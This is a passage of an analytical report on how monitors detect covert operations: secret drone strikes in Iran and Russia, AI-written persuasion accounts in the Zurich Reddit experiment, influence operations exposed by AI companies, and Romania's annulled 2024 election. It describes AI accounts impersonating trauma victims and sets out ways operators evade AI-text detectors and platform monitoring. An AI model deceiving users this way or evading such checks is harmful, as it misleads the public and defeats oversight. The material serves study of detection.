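Early on 13 June 2025, drones and missiles launched from inside Iran struck the country's air defences and missile launchers. More than 200 Israeli aircraft then attacked over 100 targets, according to CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*. Ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials told ProPublica that about 70 commandos, recruited from Iran and neighbouring countries, had carried out the first attacks on the ground. The commandos worked for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

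The officials said the Mossad had planned the attack for more than a year. Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025), based on Associated Press interviews with Israeli officials, describes at least three years of groundwork. The Associated Press could not verify some of their claims. An Israeli official said in Ynetnews' *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals* that Iranian intelligence had detected none of the preparations.

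Iranian statements support part of this account. Iran's police chief said that officers had found several vehicles carrying small drones. Shafaq News' *Iran busts Mossad cell* (2025) reports that police raided a property in Rey, south of Tehran, on 16 June and said they found 33 launch platforms, dozens of drone wings and over 200 kilograms of explosives. According to The New Region's *Iran says Iraq helped uncover drone-carrying vehicle* (2025), police also said that Iraq had helped stop three vehicles loaded with drones and explosives. The police had an interest in showing successes, and their claims do not establish that every find belonged to the Mossad.

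Border guards and counter-intelligence officers were best placed to notice something before the attack. The border guards had to pick out a few shipments on routes where smuggling is common. Counter-intelligence had more people to watch. If each of the 70 commandos had a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, there was about a 50% chance that all of them would stay silent for a year. The Mossad could improve those odds with measures such as psychological evaluations, repeated lie-detector tests and help with relatives' medical care.

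Iranian officials also apparently assumed that Israel would not attack while Iran was negotiating with the United States. The police in Rey acted on reports of suspicious activity, so ordinary people may have been able to notice signs of the site. But the raid came three days after the attack began, when people across the country were looking for drones.

### Searches, arrests and a drone law

The day after Ukraine's attack, Russian police began searching lorries on a large scale. This caused traffic jams several kilometres long in the Irkutsk region, according to Militarnyi's *Truck Drivers Share Their Role in Operation Spider’s Web*. The attack used five lorries in a country with millions, so even a good search would mostly stop innocent drivers. Russia also moved bombers to more remote bases, though some of these moves may have been routine.

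The FSB arrested the four surviving drivers, who spent more than 15 months in detention. Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026) reported that a Moscow court released them in September 2026 after prosecutors conceded that the evidence was insufficient. The case remained open.

Iran made far more arrests. State media reported 700 people held for espionage, while Iran Human Rights' *Islamic Republic Intensifies Repressive Measures; Widespread Arrests Continue in Iran* (2025) counted more than 900 arrests. Police arrested most of these people after searching their phones in the street and reportedly finding material such as footage of Israeli strikes. Even if all 70 commandos had been among the 900, they would have made up less than 8%. The Mossad had other helpers too, but having a video of a strike on a phone is weak evidence that someone helped the Mossad.

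Iran's new drone law may be more useful. A defence ministry spokesman said in a televised interview, reported by Iran International, that the law covers manufacturing, imports and exports, and that drones should need ownership papers, much as cars do, and flight permits. Smugglers will not register their drones, but police who find an unregistered one can act without first proving its purpose.

### How far AI guided the drones

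People flew Ukraine's drones. Zelensky said that each one had its own operator, and according to Janes, control footage suggested that the operators had steered them through Russia's mobile phone network, possibly from Ukraine. The drones used ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that can keep an aircraft stable and follow a preset route without AI.

The SBU, which carried out the attack, is the only source for the claim that some drones lost their signal and finished the mission "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* found no public confirmation that any drone had struck autonomously. It concluded that image-recognition software, possibly trained on old bombers in a Ukrainian museum, had probably helped the pilots aim. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the Institute for the Study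 of War judged that drones with machine vision could follow a moving target but still needed a person to choose it.

According to the officer Euronews quotes, Israel used AI to sort through intelligence when choosing people and sites to attack, which is a different task from flying a drone.

Ukraine has since given its drones more autonomy. In June 2026 the defence ministry described medium-range drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, then lock on when they recognise a targeted type of equipment, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026). An attacker with such drones would need fewer pilots, so fewer people could leak the plan. CSIS recommends denying attackers the use of mobile networks near important sites, but this would do little against a drone that needs no connection.

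### One factory or five hundred workshops

Ukraine makes most of its small drones very differently from Alabuga. In 2025 Ukrainian officials said the country had about 500 drone makers, compared with seven before Russia's full-scale invasion. The defence ministry planned to buy around 4.5 million small attack drones that year, and by 2026 officials put the industry's capacity at more than eight million a year. Actual output may have been lower, since the state lacked the money to buy that many.

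If 500 makers shared 4.5 million drones a year equally, each would assemble 9,000, or about 25 a day. In practice, a few large firms make many more and small ones far fewer. A workshop making 25 a day could fit into rented rooms with a few benches. It would look like any other small business from above, because it would need no new housing for workers and assembly uses too little electricity to require unusual cooling equipment.

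Dispersal makes individual workshops hard to find, but it doesn't hide the industry as a whole. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance per year of finding any given workshop, independently of the others.

| Workshops | Chance of finding at least one in a year | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 5 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.03 |

The monitor would almost certainly learn that a 500-workshop industry existed but could locate only about 1% of the workshops, which would hinder a government that wants to bomb or sanction the makers. A group with three workshops would probably remain entirely unknown. The same is true of covert computing networks.

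Ukraine is an imperfect example because its drone industry is not secret. Manufacturers may hide their addresses to avoid Russian missile strikes, but they recruit openly and sell to the army. A secret producer could do neither, so it would struggle to grow to anything like the size of Ukraine's industry.

### The traces that remain

Small producers still need parts, practice and people, which leave traces. Other businesses and hobbyists leave most of the same traces, so each trace is weak evidence by itself.

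| Trace | Who might notice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk orders of motors, batteries and chips | Suppliers, customs, banks | A drone shop, a farm supplier or a film company |
| Test flights | Neighbours, aviation authorities | Hobby flying or surveying |
| Radio signals | Telecoms regulators, military listening posts | Any remote-controlled aircraft |
| Recruits | Friends, employers, the police | An ordinary technical job |
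| Explosives | Chemical suppliers, police, neighbours | Mining, demolition or quarrying |

Bulk orders become much less informative as the stock of drones shrinks. A small drone of this type has four motors, so 4.5 million drones need 18 million motors, enough to be visible in trade statistics, while Ukraine's 117 drones needed 468. Test flights and radio signals also become rarer, and a monitor would have to be nearby at the right time to detect them.

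Explosives are the most promising of these traces because fewer people have a lawful reason to buy them. European Union law already requires sellers to report, within 24 hours, suspicious purchases of certain chemicals used to make explosives. A government could use such reports to narrow the list of suspects before looking at drone parts. The method would not help against a group that steals military explosives or receives them from a foreign state.

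### Could a private group or a faction do the same?

Cost would not stop a private group. The software was free, and CSIS puts the price of the Ukrainian drones at $600 to $1,000 each, so 117 of them would cost about $70,000 to $117,000.

The rest of the operation would be much harder to copy. Ukraine had agents in Russia, skilled pilots and months of practice at moving goods across a hostile border. Its commanders were beyond the reach of Russian police, but a group plotting against its own government would have to live among the people searching for it. Israel spent years recruiting and vetting its agents. States have also been behind other attacks of this kind. German authorities identified two Russian intelligence suspects in a drone attack on Ukrainian planes in Leipzig, according to UNITED24 Media's *Germany Identifies Russian-Backed Suspects in Leipzig Drone Sabotage*.

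Even a successful strike would not give a private group lasting control. Russia went on bombing Ukraine after the attack. Iran launched over 100 drones at Israel about six hours after the first strikes on it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025). A group that wanted to rule would need forces to hold the capital after the strike, and those would be harder to hide than the drones. It could instead threaten further attacks, but each threat would give the police another reason to search and perhaps another lead.

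A faction inside the state is a more serious danger because it may already command such forces. Israel killed many of Iran's senior commanders at the start of its campaign, and coup plotters could use drones in the same way against officers likely to resist them. They would not have to smuggle anything, because an army unit can order drones, store explosives, train pilots and test weapons as part of its normal work. Customs officers and neighbours would notice nothing unusual. The best chance of detecting the plot would be through the army's own records, if outside auditors regularly counted the unit's drones and checked who could authorise their use.

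## AI accounts on Reddit, and influence operations found by AI companies

An influence operation leaves traces in accounts, posts and, if the operator uses a commercial AI model, prompts. It needs no workshop or smuggled parts that monitors could look for. Monitors rarely find out how many fake accounts they have missed, because only the operator knows the true number. An exception is an experiment that University of Zurich researchers, who were not trying to gain power, ran on the discussion site Reddit. They later disclosed how many AI accounts they had created, so anyone can work out what share Reddit removed.

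### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, the team posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview. People on this forum state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

The team's unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how software chose posts that could be answered without knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third condition, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained on comments that had earned deltas, imitated the forum's style.

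For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge picked the winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content. One of the team's accounts then posted it after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes.

The team launched 34 accounts, and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Those accounts could still read the forum, but nobody else there could see their posts. The other 13 carried on, with about 10 to 15 posts a day in a forum that averaged 7,000 a day. The team counted 1,783 comments in total, according to 404 Media's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The archive that the moderators later released has 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

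No outsider uncovered the experiment. The researchers told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company learned of it only afterwards.

The draft gives these persuasion rates:

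| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, imitating the forum's style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

These rates come from 478 posts. The team had commented on 1,061 but left out those that were later deleted, which would inflate the rates if unpersuaded posters were more likely to delete their posts. Over the whole experiment, the accounts earned 137 deltas, or 7.7% of all their comments, which is less than half the best rate in the table but well above the human rate. Knowing the poster's background made almost no difference.

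#### The ethical objections

The forum's users had not agreed to take part. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, *META*, 2025) also complained that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" approved by the university's ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

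The researchers replied that people who know about an experiment behave differently, and that a real manipulator would not ask for consent. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum without deceiving anyone. Testing on a copy can measure how convincing a comment is, but not whether a live community would notice the accounts. The university gave the lead investigator a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

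### What the 21 banned accounts show

Reddit removed 62% of the 34 accounts. With so few accounts, the underlying removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 76%. Even that range assumes Reddit caught each account independently, but one team created them all, so a single giveaway may have exposed many at once.

The 62% also measures spam filtering rather than how well Reddit recognises AI. The researchers attributed the bans to Reddit's automated spam filters, and such filters can react to a new account's behaviour without checking who wrote its text. Reddit did not discover the operation, even though it removed most of the accounts.

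Accounts that survived the first two weeks seem to have been fairly safe. Thirteen accounts stayed active for another three and a half months, or about 45 account-months in total, without a ban. If the monthly chance of a ban had been above 6.4%, the chance of seeing no bans over that time would have been below 5%. An operator who expects early losses can open more accounts. At the same survival rate, about 2,600 new accounts would leave 1,000 working.

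According to the draft, users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. But the forum's rules limit what users can say about each other, so some may have suspected AI without saying so, which weakens the evidence that nobody noticed. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 did not forbid discussing the fake accounts under that post.

The comments had a recognisable style. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the released archive and found that half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words long. About 75% appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, and 65% claimed personal experience. They made more claims to authority and disagreed more openly than human counter-arguments on the forum. But Jaidka and Ahmed already knew which comments to analyse, whereas a moderator reading one of them in a busy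 thread would have seen only a confident, rather long reply.

### What each observer can see

Several organisations can watch for influence operations, and each sees a different part.

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Social media platform | When accounts were opened, where they log in, when they post and which ones act together | What wrote the text, and who gave the orders |
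| AI provider | Prompts, drafts and sometimes the operator's plans | Where the text ends up, and work done with other models |
| Outside researchers | Public posts and follower counts | Logins, prompts and most deleted material |

Platforms look for coordination by linking accounts that post the same web addresses, images or phrases within a short time. A few shared links mean little, but fifty accounts that repeatedly post the same picture within minutes of each other are unlikely to be acting independently. The Zurich accounts left almost no evidence of this kind. Their 1,532 archived comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so two of the accounts hardly ever appeared in the same discussion.

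Platforms can also publish some of the data they hold on accounts. X now shows where accounts are based, and *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) found that this made accounts with a false location less active. Operators can try to hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), as Russian users of ChatGPT have done to get around OpenAI's ban on access from Russia.

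Google can look for influence operations both on YouTube and in the use of its AI model, Gemini. In the second quarter of 2025, it removed nearly 11,000 YouTube channels and other accounts that it tied to state-backed campaigns, most of them linked to China. AI providers usually find far fewer accounts but learn more about the people behind them.

In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operator that ran more than 100 fake political personas on X and Facebook for several clients. The operator used Anthropic's model Claude to decide when each persona should comment, like or share, so Anthropic could see from the prompts that the accounts belonged together. Normally only a platform could work that out. The personas had interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

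### Operators who asked ChatGPT to polish their reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the company learned of a large Chinese operation when a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations". According to the reports, the operation involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. Some of these tactics were already coercive, such as impersonating American officials to intimidate critics and publishing dissidents' personal details.

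In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user came back with a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag named in the status report and found it on X, YouTube, the blogging site Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. None of the YouTube videos had more than four views, and the operation's most viewed image on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The accounts that OpenAI found had several of the traces the Zurich team avoided. Many were created in the same few days in late October, and they shared memes and hashtags.

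The wider effort was much older. One report described spreading a false death notice for the dissident Jie Lijian, and OpenAI found matching posts from August 2023. In May 2024, OpenAI exposed a website connected to the operation. Outsiders had therefore seen parts of the operation for more than two years before OpenAI described its organisation in February 2026.

Officials may exaggerate their achievements in the status reports to please their superiors. OpenAI could match some of the claims to real posts but could not confirm others. It also gave up its best source on the operation when it banned the account. American officials may have faced a similar choice between acting and continuing to watch in the Megaspeed case.

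#### Human writers and false fronts

A case from October 2026 shows how little of a campaign's text an AI provider may see. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* covers a Russian operation in Latin America, which the company calls Dark Clark, and an Iranian one, Bogus Bylines. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

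The Russians ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center through an invented person, "Mia Clark". It recruited researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees wrote much of what the center published. AI-text detectors would have correctly classified that work as human-written. One incident in the operators' reports dates from May 2026, so the operation had run for about five months or more when OpenAI exposed it.

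False fronts can be detected without technical tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company banned Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. An editor could have discovered the deception by calling any of the three.

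### Can software recognise AI text?

The best detectors do well on ordinary passages. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. Only Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, could limit false alarms to at most 0.5% of human texts and still reliably catch AI text.

Even that rate is a problem when AI comments are rare. Suppose AI accounts post 15 of the 7,000 daily comments on r/changemyview, and a detector catches 90% of those 15, or 13.5 a day.

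| Human comments wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 349 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 35 | 28% |
| 0.05% | 3.5 | 79% |

Moderators can do much better by judging accounts instead of single comments. If AI wrote all 100 of an account's comments, the same detector would flag about 90 of them. At a 0.5% false-alarm rate, it would flag at most one or two of 100 comments from a typical human. But false alarms tend to fall on the same people. The detector may repeatedly flag someone who writes stiffly or uses AI to correct their English. An operator can also post only a few comments from each account, but would then need many more new accounts, the kind that Reddit's spam filters caught.

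Other detectors work only for certain models. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran two detectors over 223,775 Reddit comments and found that machine-like comments had not increased faster in forums where people seek information than in others. One of the detectors, Fast-DetectGPT, could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's comments. The Zurich team also used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the released archive doesn't show which model wrote which comment. Detectors can support broad comparisons between forums and still miss a small operation, since the Zurich accounts wrote only about 0.2% of their forum's comments.

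Operators can also run detectors on their own drafts and post one that evades detection. The Zurich team generated 16 drafts for each post. If each draft independently had a 10% chance of evading a detector, there would be an 81% chance that at least one did. In practice the chance would be lower because the drafts would share some stylistic features, but an operator can generate more drafts.

Another option is to check that users are human. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) cites a press report that Reddit might ask users to show their faces to keep AI bots out. This would make it harder to run thousands of accounts. It would do less against a team like Zurich's, which had people review every comment, because a face check can confirm that a person is present but not that they wrote the text.

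### Models on the operator's own machines

An AI provider sees prompts only if they reach its servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it on their own computers. The developer then receives no prompts, can't refuse a request and has no account to ban. The Chinese police operation used two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek and Qwen, in this way, and OpenAI learned of it only because the user mentioned it in the status reports.

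The operator also does not need the newest model. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models used to generate the Zurich comments, is an open-weight model from 2024, and Meta cannot recall downloaded copies. It can run on a single server with eight H100s, which is far too small to detect from its cooling or electricity use.

Monitors then have to rely on the platforms and on people. In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described nearly 400 pages of leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to the documents, GoLaxy built a system that collects data on individuals, profiles them psychologically and uses DeepSeek to write messages suited to each one; it also had files on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans, and had worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied the allegations.

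The leak revealed more about GoLaxy's purpose and methods than its public posts could have, much as leaked plans did for the drone factory at Alabuga. It came after the reported work in Hong Kong and Taiwan, so it gave no warning of those campaigns. But the files on Americans do not prove that GoLaxy had begun a campaign in the United States, so the leak may have come before any campaign there.

### Did the exposed operations matter?

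Many operations that AI companies expose reach almost nobody. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to stir up opposition to American data centres and asked it for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms. OpenAI rated the campaign's reach as Category One, the lowest of six on the Breakout Scale, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*.

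AI makes posts easy to write, but it doesn't supply an audience. For example, OpenAI found accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. One user generated seven posts from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

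These cases offer limited reassurance about detection because careful operators are less likely to be among them. The Chinese user carelessly gave an American company a running account of a secret police operation. An operator that used a local model, shared no images between accounts and kept its own reports offline would probably not appear in OpenAI's reports. The Zurich accounts are the closest example of such an operator, and nobody identified them until the team disclosed what it had done.

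Still, the Zurich operation was tiny, and a bigger one would have been harder to hide. At the same rate, earning 100,000 deltas would have taken about 1.3 million comments and 25,000 accounts, of which Reddit would have banned around 15,000. A platform that bans 15,000 similar accounts has a much better chance of noticing that they belong together. The comparison is rough, because silent readers may also change their minds and because people on r/changemyview are unusually willing to do so.

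An operator can avoid that trade-off by publishing in outlets that already have an audience. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names, and Dark Clark was the first operation that OpenAI had disrupted and rated Category Five. Such ratings can be wrong. OpenAI put an earlier Russian operation, Stop News, in Category Three largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites, which OpenAI (2025) later acknowledged were probably fictional. Still, a hundred articles in real publications can reach many readers without any fake social media accounts for a platform to find. The editors who accept the articles are best placed to notice the deception, and can check by asking to speak to the author.

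## Romania's annulled presidential election of 2024

Romania's president is commander-in-chief and chairs the Supreme Council of National Defence, so the office carries coercive power. In December 2024 the Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election because it found that unlawful online campaigning had favoured Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had won the first round. The known role of AI was small, but the case tests what a government can learn about an influence operation before a vote and what it can prove afterwards.

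The timeline below draws mainly on the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024), and Šlerka's investigation *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu’s TikTok Campaign Playbook* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Supporters open a Telegram channel that tells volunteers how to promote Georgescu on TikTok. |
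| 24 October 2024 | Over the next month, businessman Bogdan Peșchir pays $381,000 to TikTok users who promote Georgescu. |
| About 10 November | Some 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu become very active, according to the domestic intelligence service, the SRI. |
| 20–21 November | The Central Electoral Bureau orders the removal of Georgescu videos without the legally required label, and the order goes to TikTok. |
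| 24 November | Georgescu wins the first round with 22.9% and qualifies for a run-off against Elena Lasconi on 8 December. |
| 28 November | The intelligence services brief the Supreme Council of National Defence. |
| 2 December | After a recount, the Constitutional Court confirms the first-round result. |
| 4 December | President Klaus Iohannis declassifies the intelligence files. |
| 6 December | The court unanimously annuls the whole election. |
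| March 2025 | Police arrest Peșchir, and the electoral bureau bars Georgescu from the new election. |
| May 2025 | Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, wins the new election. |
| September 2025 | The prosecutor general accuses Russia of a large campaign in Georgescu's favour. |
| September 2026 | Georgescu and 21 others go on trial over events after the annulment. |

### What the authorities and TikTok knew before the vote

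The electoral bureau noticed the unlabelled videos four days before the first round. The videos broke the advertising rules regardless of who had paid for them, so the bureau's order about them is not evidence that it had recognised a coordinated operation.

The intelligence files do not establish how much the services knew before the vote. The interior ministry reported that use of Georgescu's hashtags rose steeply from 13 November, but it had identified no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November. Views reached the hundreds of millions only after the vote. The SRI described accounts that had become active two weeks before the vote, but it may have discovered them much later. A political scientist interviewed in Ungureanu (2026), *INTERVIU. „Ce am văzut la anularea alegerilor a fost disperarea instituțiilor statului*, said it was still unclear what state institutions had known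 beforehand.

TikTok removed 66,000 fake accounts and 10 million fake followers before the first round, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Likely Kremlin-Backed Election Interference Against Romania Threatens Bucharest's Continued Support for Ukraine* (2024). Removing accounts did not mean recognising the operation behind them, as with the Zurich accounts on Reddit. In December TikTok took down a network of 27,217 accounts that had promoted Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR.

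TikTok also held records of Peșchir's payments from the start. He paid many of the users in virtual gifts, which viewers buy from TikTok and send to people broadcasting live. The company confirmed his identity to the Romanian authorities on 28 November, after people had begun publicly debating his account.

The table gives the warning time before each round for three possible dates of detection.

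| Detected on | Warning before the first round | Warning before the run-off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November: order to remove videos | 4 days | 18 days |
| 28 November: intelligence briefing | −4 days | 10 days |
| 4 December: files become public | −10 days | 4 days |

The briefing gives the earliest firm date for detection of a wider operation. The court annulled the election eight days later, two days before the run-off, when Romanians abroad had already begun voting. This response was far quicker than the sanctions on Alabuga or the blacklisting of Megaspeed, but it came too late to protect the first round. The court therefore had to choose between cancelling the election and letting the run-off go ahead with the evidence unchecked.

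### Fake accounts, hidden payments and Russia

The evidence that fake accounts promoted Georgescu is strong, because TikTok itself found a network of 27,217 of them. A seller of fake engagement ran the accounts, which mostly posted comments. They had 70,800 followers in total, an average of fewer than three each, so they depended on other people's videos for an audience. Prosecutors also describe a network of more than 20,000 accounts that posted over 2.1 million comments, or roughly 100 each.

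The SRI's own figure of 25,000 accounts is less certain. TikTok said it had neither found nor received evidence of a coordinated network of that size, according to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*. That statement is hard to reconcile with the December removal unless TikTok made it before the removal or was referring to different accounts.

The payments are the best-documented part of the case. TikTok confirmed the $381,000, and prosecutors later charged Peșchir with 265 counts of bribing voters, involving about $879,000 in gifts over a longer period. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. Supporters can spend money without a candidate's knowledge, but prosecutors say messages show that Georgescu knew of Peșchir's intentions.

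Another part of the online campaign began with a rival party. The interior ministry's file described more than 100 influencers, with over 8 million followers in total, whose posts carried hashtags used to promote Georgescu. The ministry noted that their script resembled one used for a pro-Russian candidate in Moldova. But the Romanian tax authority and journalists at Snoop found that a PR agency had commissioned the influencer campaign for the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate.

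According to the agency, someone changed its hashtag about "balance and seriousness" to one about "balance and verticality" on FameUp, the platform that hired the influencers. Comments supporting Georgescu then appeared under the posts. The agency filed a criminal complaint against an unknown person, and FameUp denied working for Georgescu. The change may be a sign of hijacking, but the influencers' fees are not evidence that Russia or Georgescu's supporters paid for this part of the campaign.

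Foreign direction is much harder to establish. According to leaked investigation documents, the computers behind one network were in Turkey, and its operators registered accounts with a Russian email service, which people outside Russia can also use. The files also reported 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, but DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) noted that the agencies had given no concrete evidence. Romania's telecommunications service said it had blocked the attacks on its systems and found no sign that voting data had been compromised.

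The prosecutor general, Alex Florența, presented a stronger case in September 2025. He accused Russia of using bots and trolls, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). He cited Russian-language letters, trips to Moscow and meetings with the Russian ambassador as proof of links between Russia and Horațiu Potra, a mercenary leader close to Georgescu. He also said that many of the websites used in Romania had targeted people in other countries, according to Romania Insider's *Case involving ex-presidential candidate Călin Georgescu is “most serious in 35 years”*.

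This makes Russian involvement plausible, but Potra's contacts do not show who ordered the TikTok comments. The trial may not settle that either. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the two men of discussing a plan to turn protests violent after the annulment.

There is also little public evidence about the role of AI. The court found that a candidate had made manipulative use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but the European Court's summary of the ruling gives no example. Agerpres' account of the files describes paid influencers, fake accounts and volunteers with prepared messages, none of which requires generative AI. The campaigners exploited TikTok's recommendation system, which uses machine learning, but they did not build it.

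### Why the author and the effect are hard to prove

Fake engagement is so cheap that its scale is weak evidence of who paid for it. To test a website that prosecutors had linked to the campaign, Šlerka's newsroom bought 1,000 likes for a cat video. They cost less than three euros and arrived within minutes. The site charged about €236 for 100,000 likes. At that price, all 63.8 million fake likes that TikTok says it blocked or removed in Romania between September and December 2024 would have cost about €150,000. A state, a businessman or a political party could afford that.

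To identify the customer, investigators need payment records, messages or a witness, because even the seller may know only a false name.

Measuring the effect on votes is a separate problem. A poll taken between 15 and 20 November gave Georgescu 6.2%, about 17 points below his result. Either his support grew late or the poll missed it, but the gap does not show what caused that support. Georgescu had real volunteers and a message that appealed to people who distrusted politicians. In a 2024 survey, up to 90% of young Romanians called politicians dishonest.

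He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, who missed the run-off. If the people won over by the unlawful campaigning would otherwise have stayed at home, it would have had to win him at least that many votes, about a sixth of his total, to change who reached the run-off. Nobody has published an estimate precise enough to settle whether it did.

Fake likes and comments can lead TikTok to recommend a genuine video to more people, who then share it themselves, so counting the people who saw a fake comment would not be enough to measure their effect on the election. Researchers would need TikTok's internal records to estimate how many recommendations the fake engagement caused, and then evidence of how the recommended videos changed people's votes.

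### The dispute over the annulment

The presidency defends the annulment on three grounds that do not rely on proof of Russian involvement: opaque use of social media algorithms and funding, unlabelled advertising, and Georgescu's declaration of zero spending. It concedes that the evidence was incomplete at the time but says later checks confirmed it (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*). In its view, the court had to establish only that someone had seriously distorted the election and did not have to measure the effect on votes.

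President Dan also said in Agerpres' *Nicușor Dan* (2026) that the ruling did not rest directly on Russian interference, though he maintained that Russia had tried to manipulate the election.

This is a reasonable argument for punishing a candidate who breaks the rules, but a weaker one for cancelling everyone's votes, 77% of which went to other candidates. Lasconi, who lost her place in the run-off, condemned the decision. Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called it a black stain on the court's history (Novacovici, 2026, *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*). AUR, the Kremlin and US Vice President JD Vance also oppose the annulment, while officials in Brussels defended it.

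Critics also object to the procedure. The court had confirmed the result only four days before annulling it, and Georgescu complained that he had no chance to answer the accusations. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his application without deciding whether the annulment was justified, mainly because the right to free elections he invoked covers legislatures and not Romania's presidency. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, said that courts should not cancel elections based on classified intelligence alone.

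How much proof a court should require depends on the cost of each mistake. Let M be the harm of letting a manipulated result stand and F the harm of cancelling a valid one. If p is the probability that manipulation decided the result, annulment does less expected harm when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If annulling a valid result and letting a manipulated one stand are equally harmful, the probability of manipulation must exceed 50% to justify annulment. If letting a manipulated result stand is three times as harmful, the probability must exceed only 25%. Urgent action on incomplete evidence can therefore be justified.

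But acting on weak proof raises F, because voters who cannot check the evidence may stop trusting elections even when the suspicion was right. A low standard of proof also invites abuse. Someone could buy fake likes for a rival and then demand that a court annul the rival's victory.

Some of these harms persist in Romania. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) observes that each camp has found its own arguments in the absence of convincing explanations based on clear evidence. Two years after the annulment, the presidency had not published a promised report. *2024* (Elbers, 2026) reports that Dan has suggested a wider review of Russian influence may take its place.

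### Who watches for influence operations now

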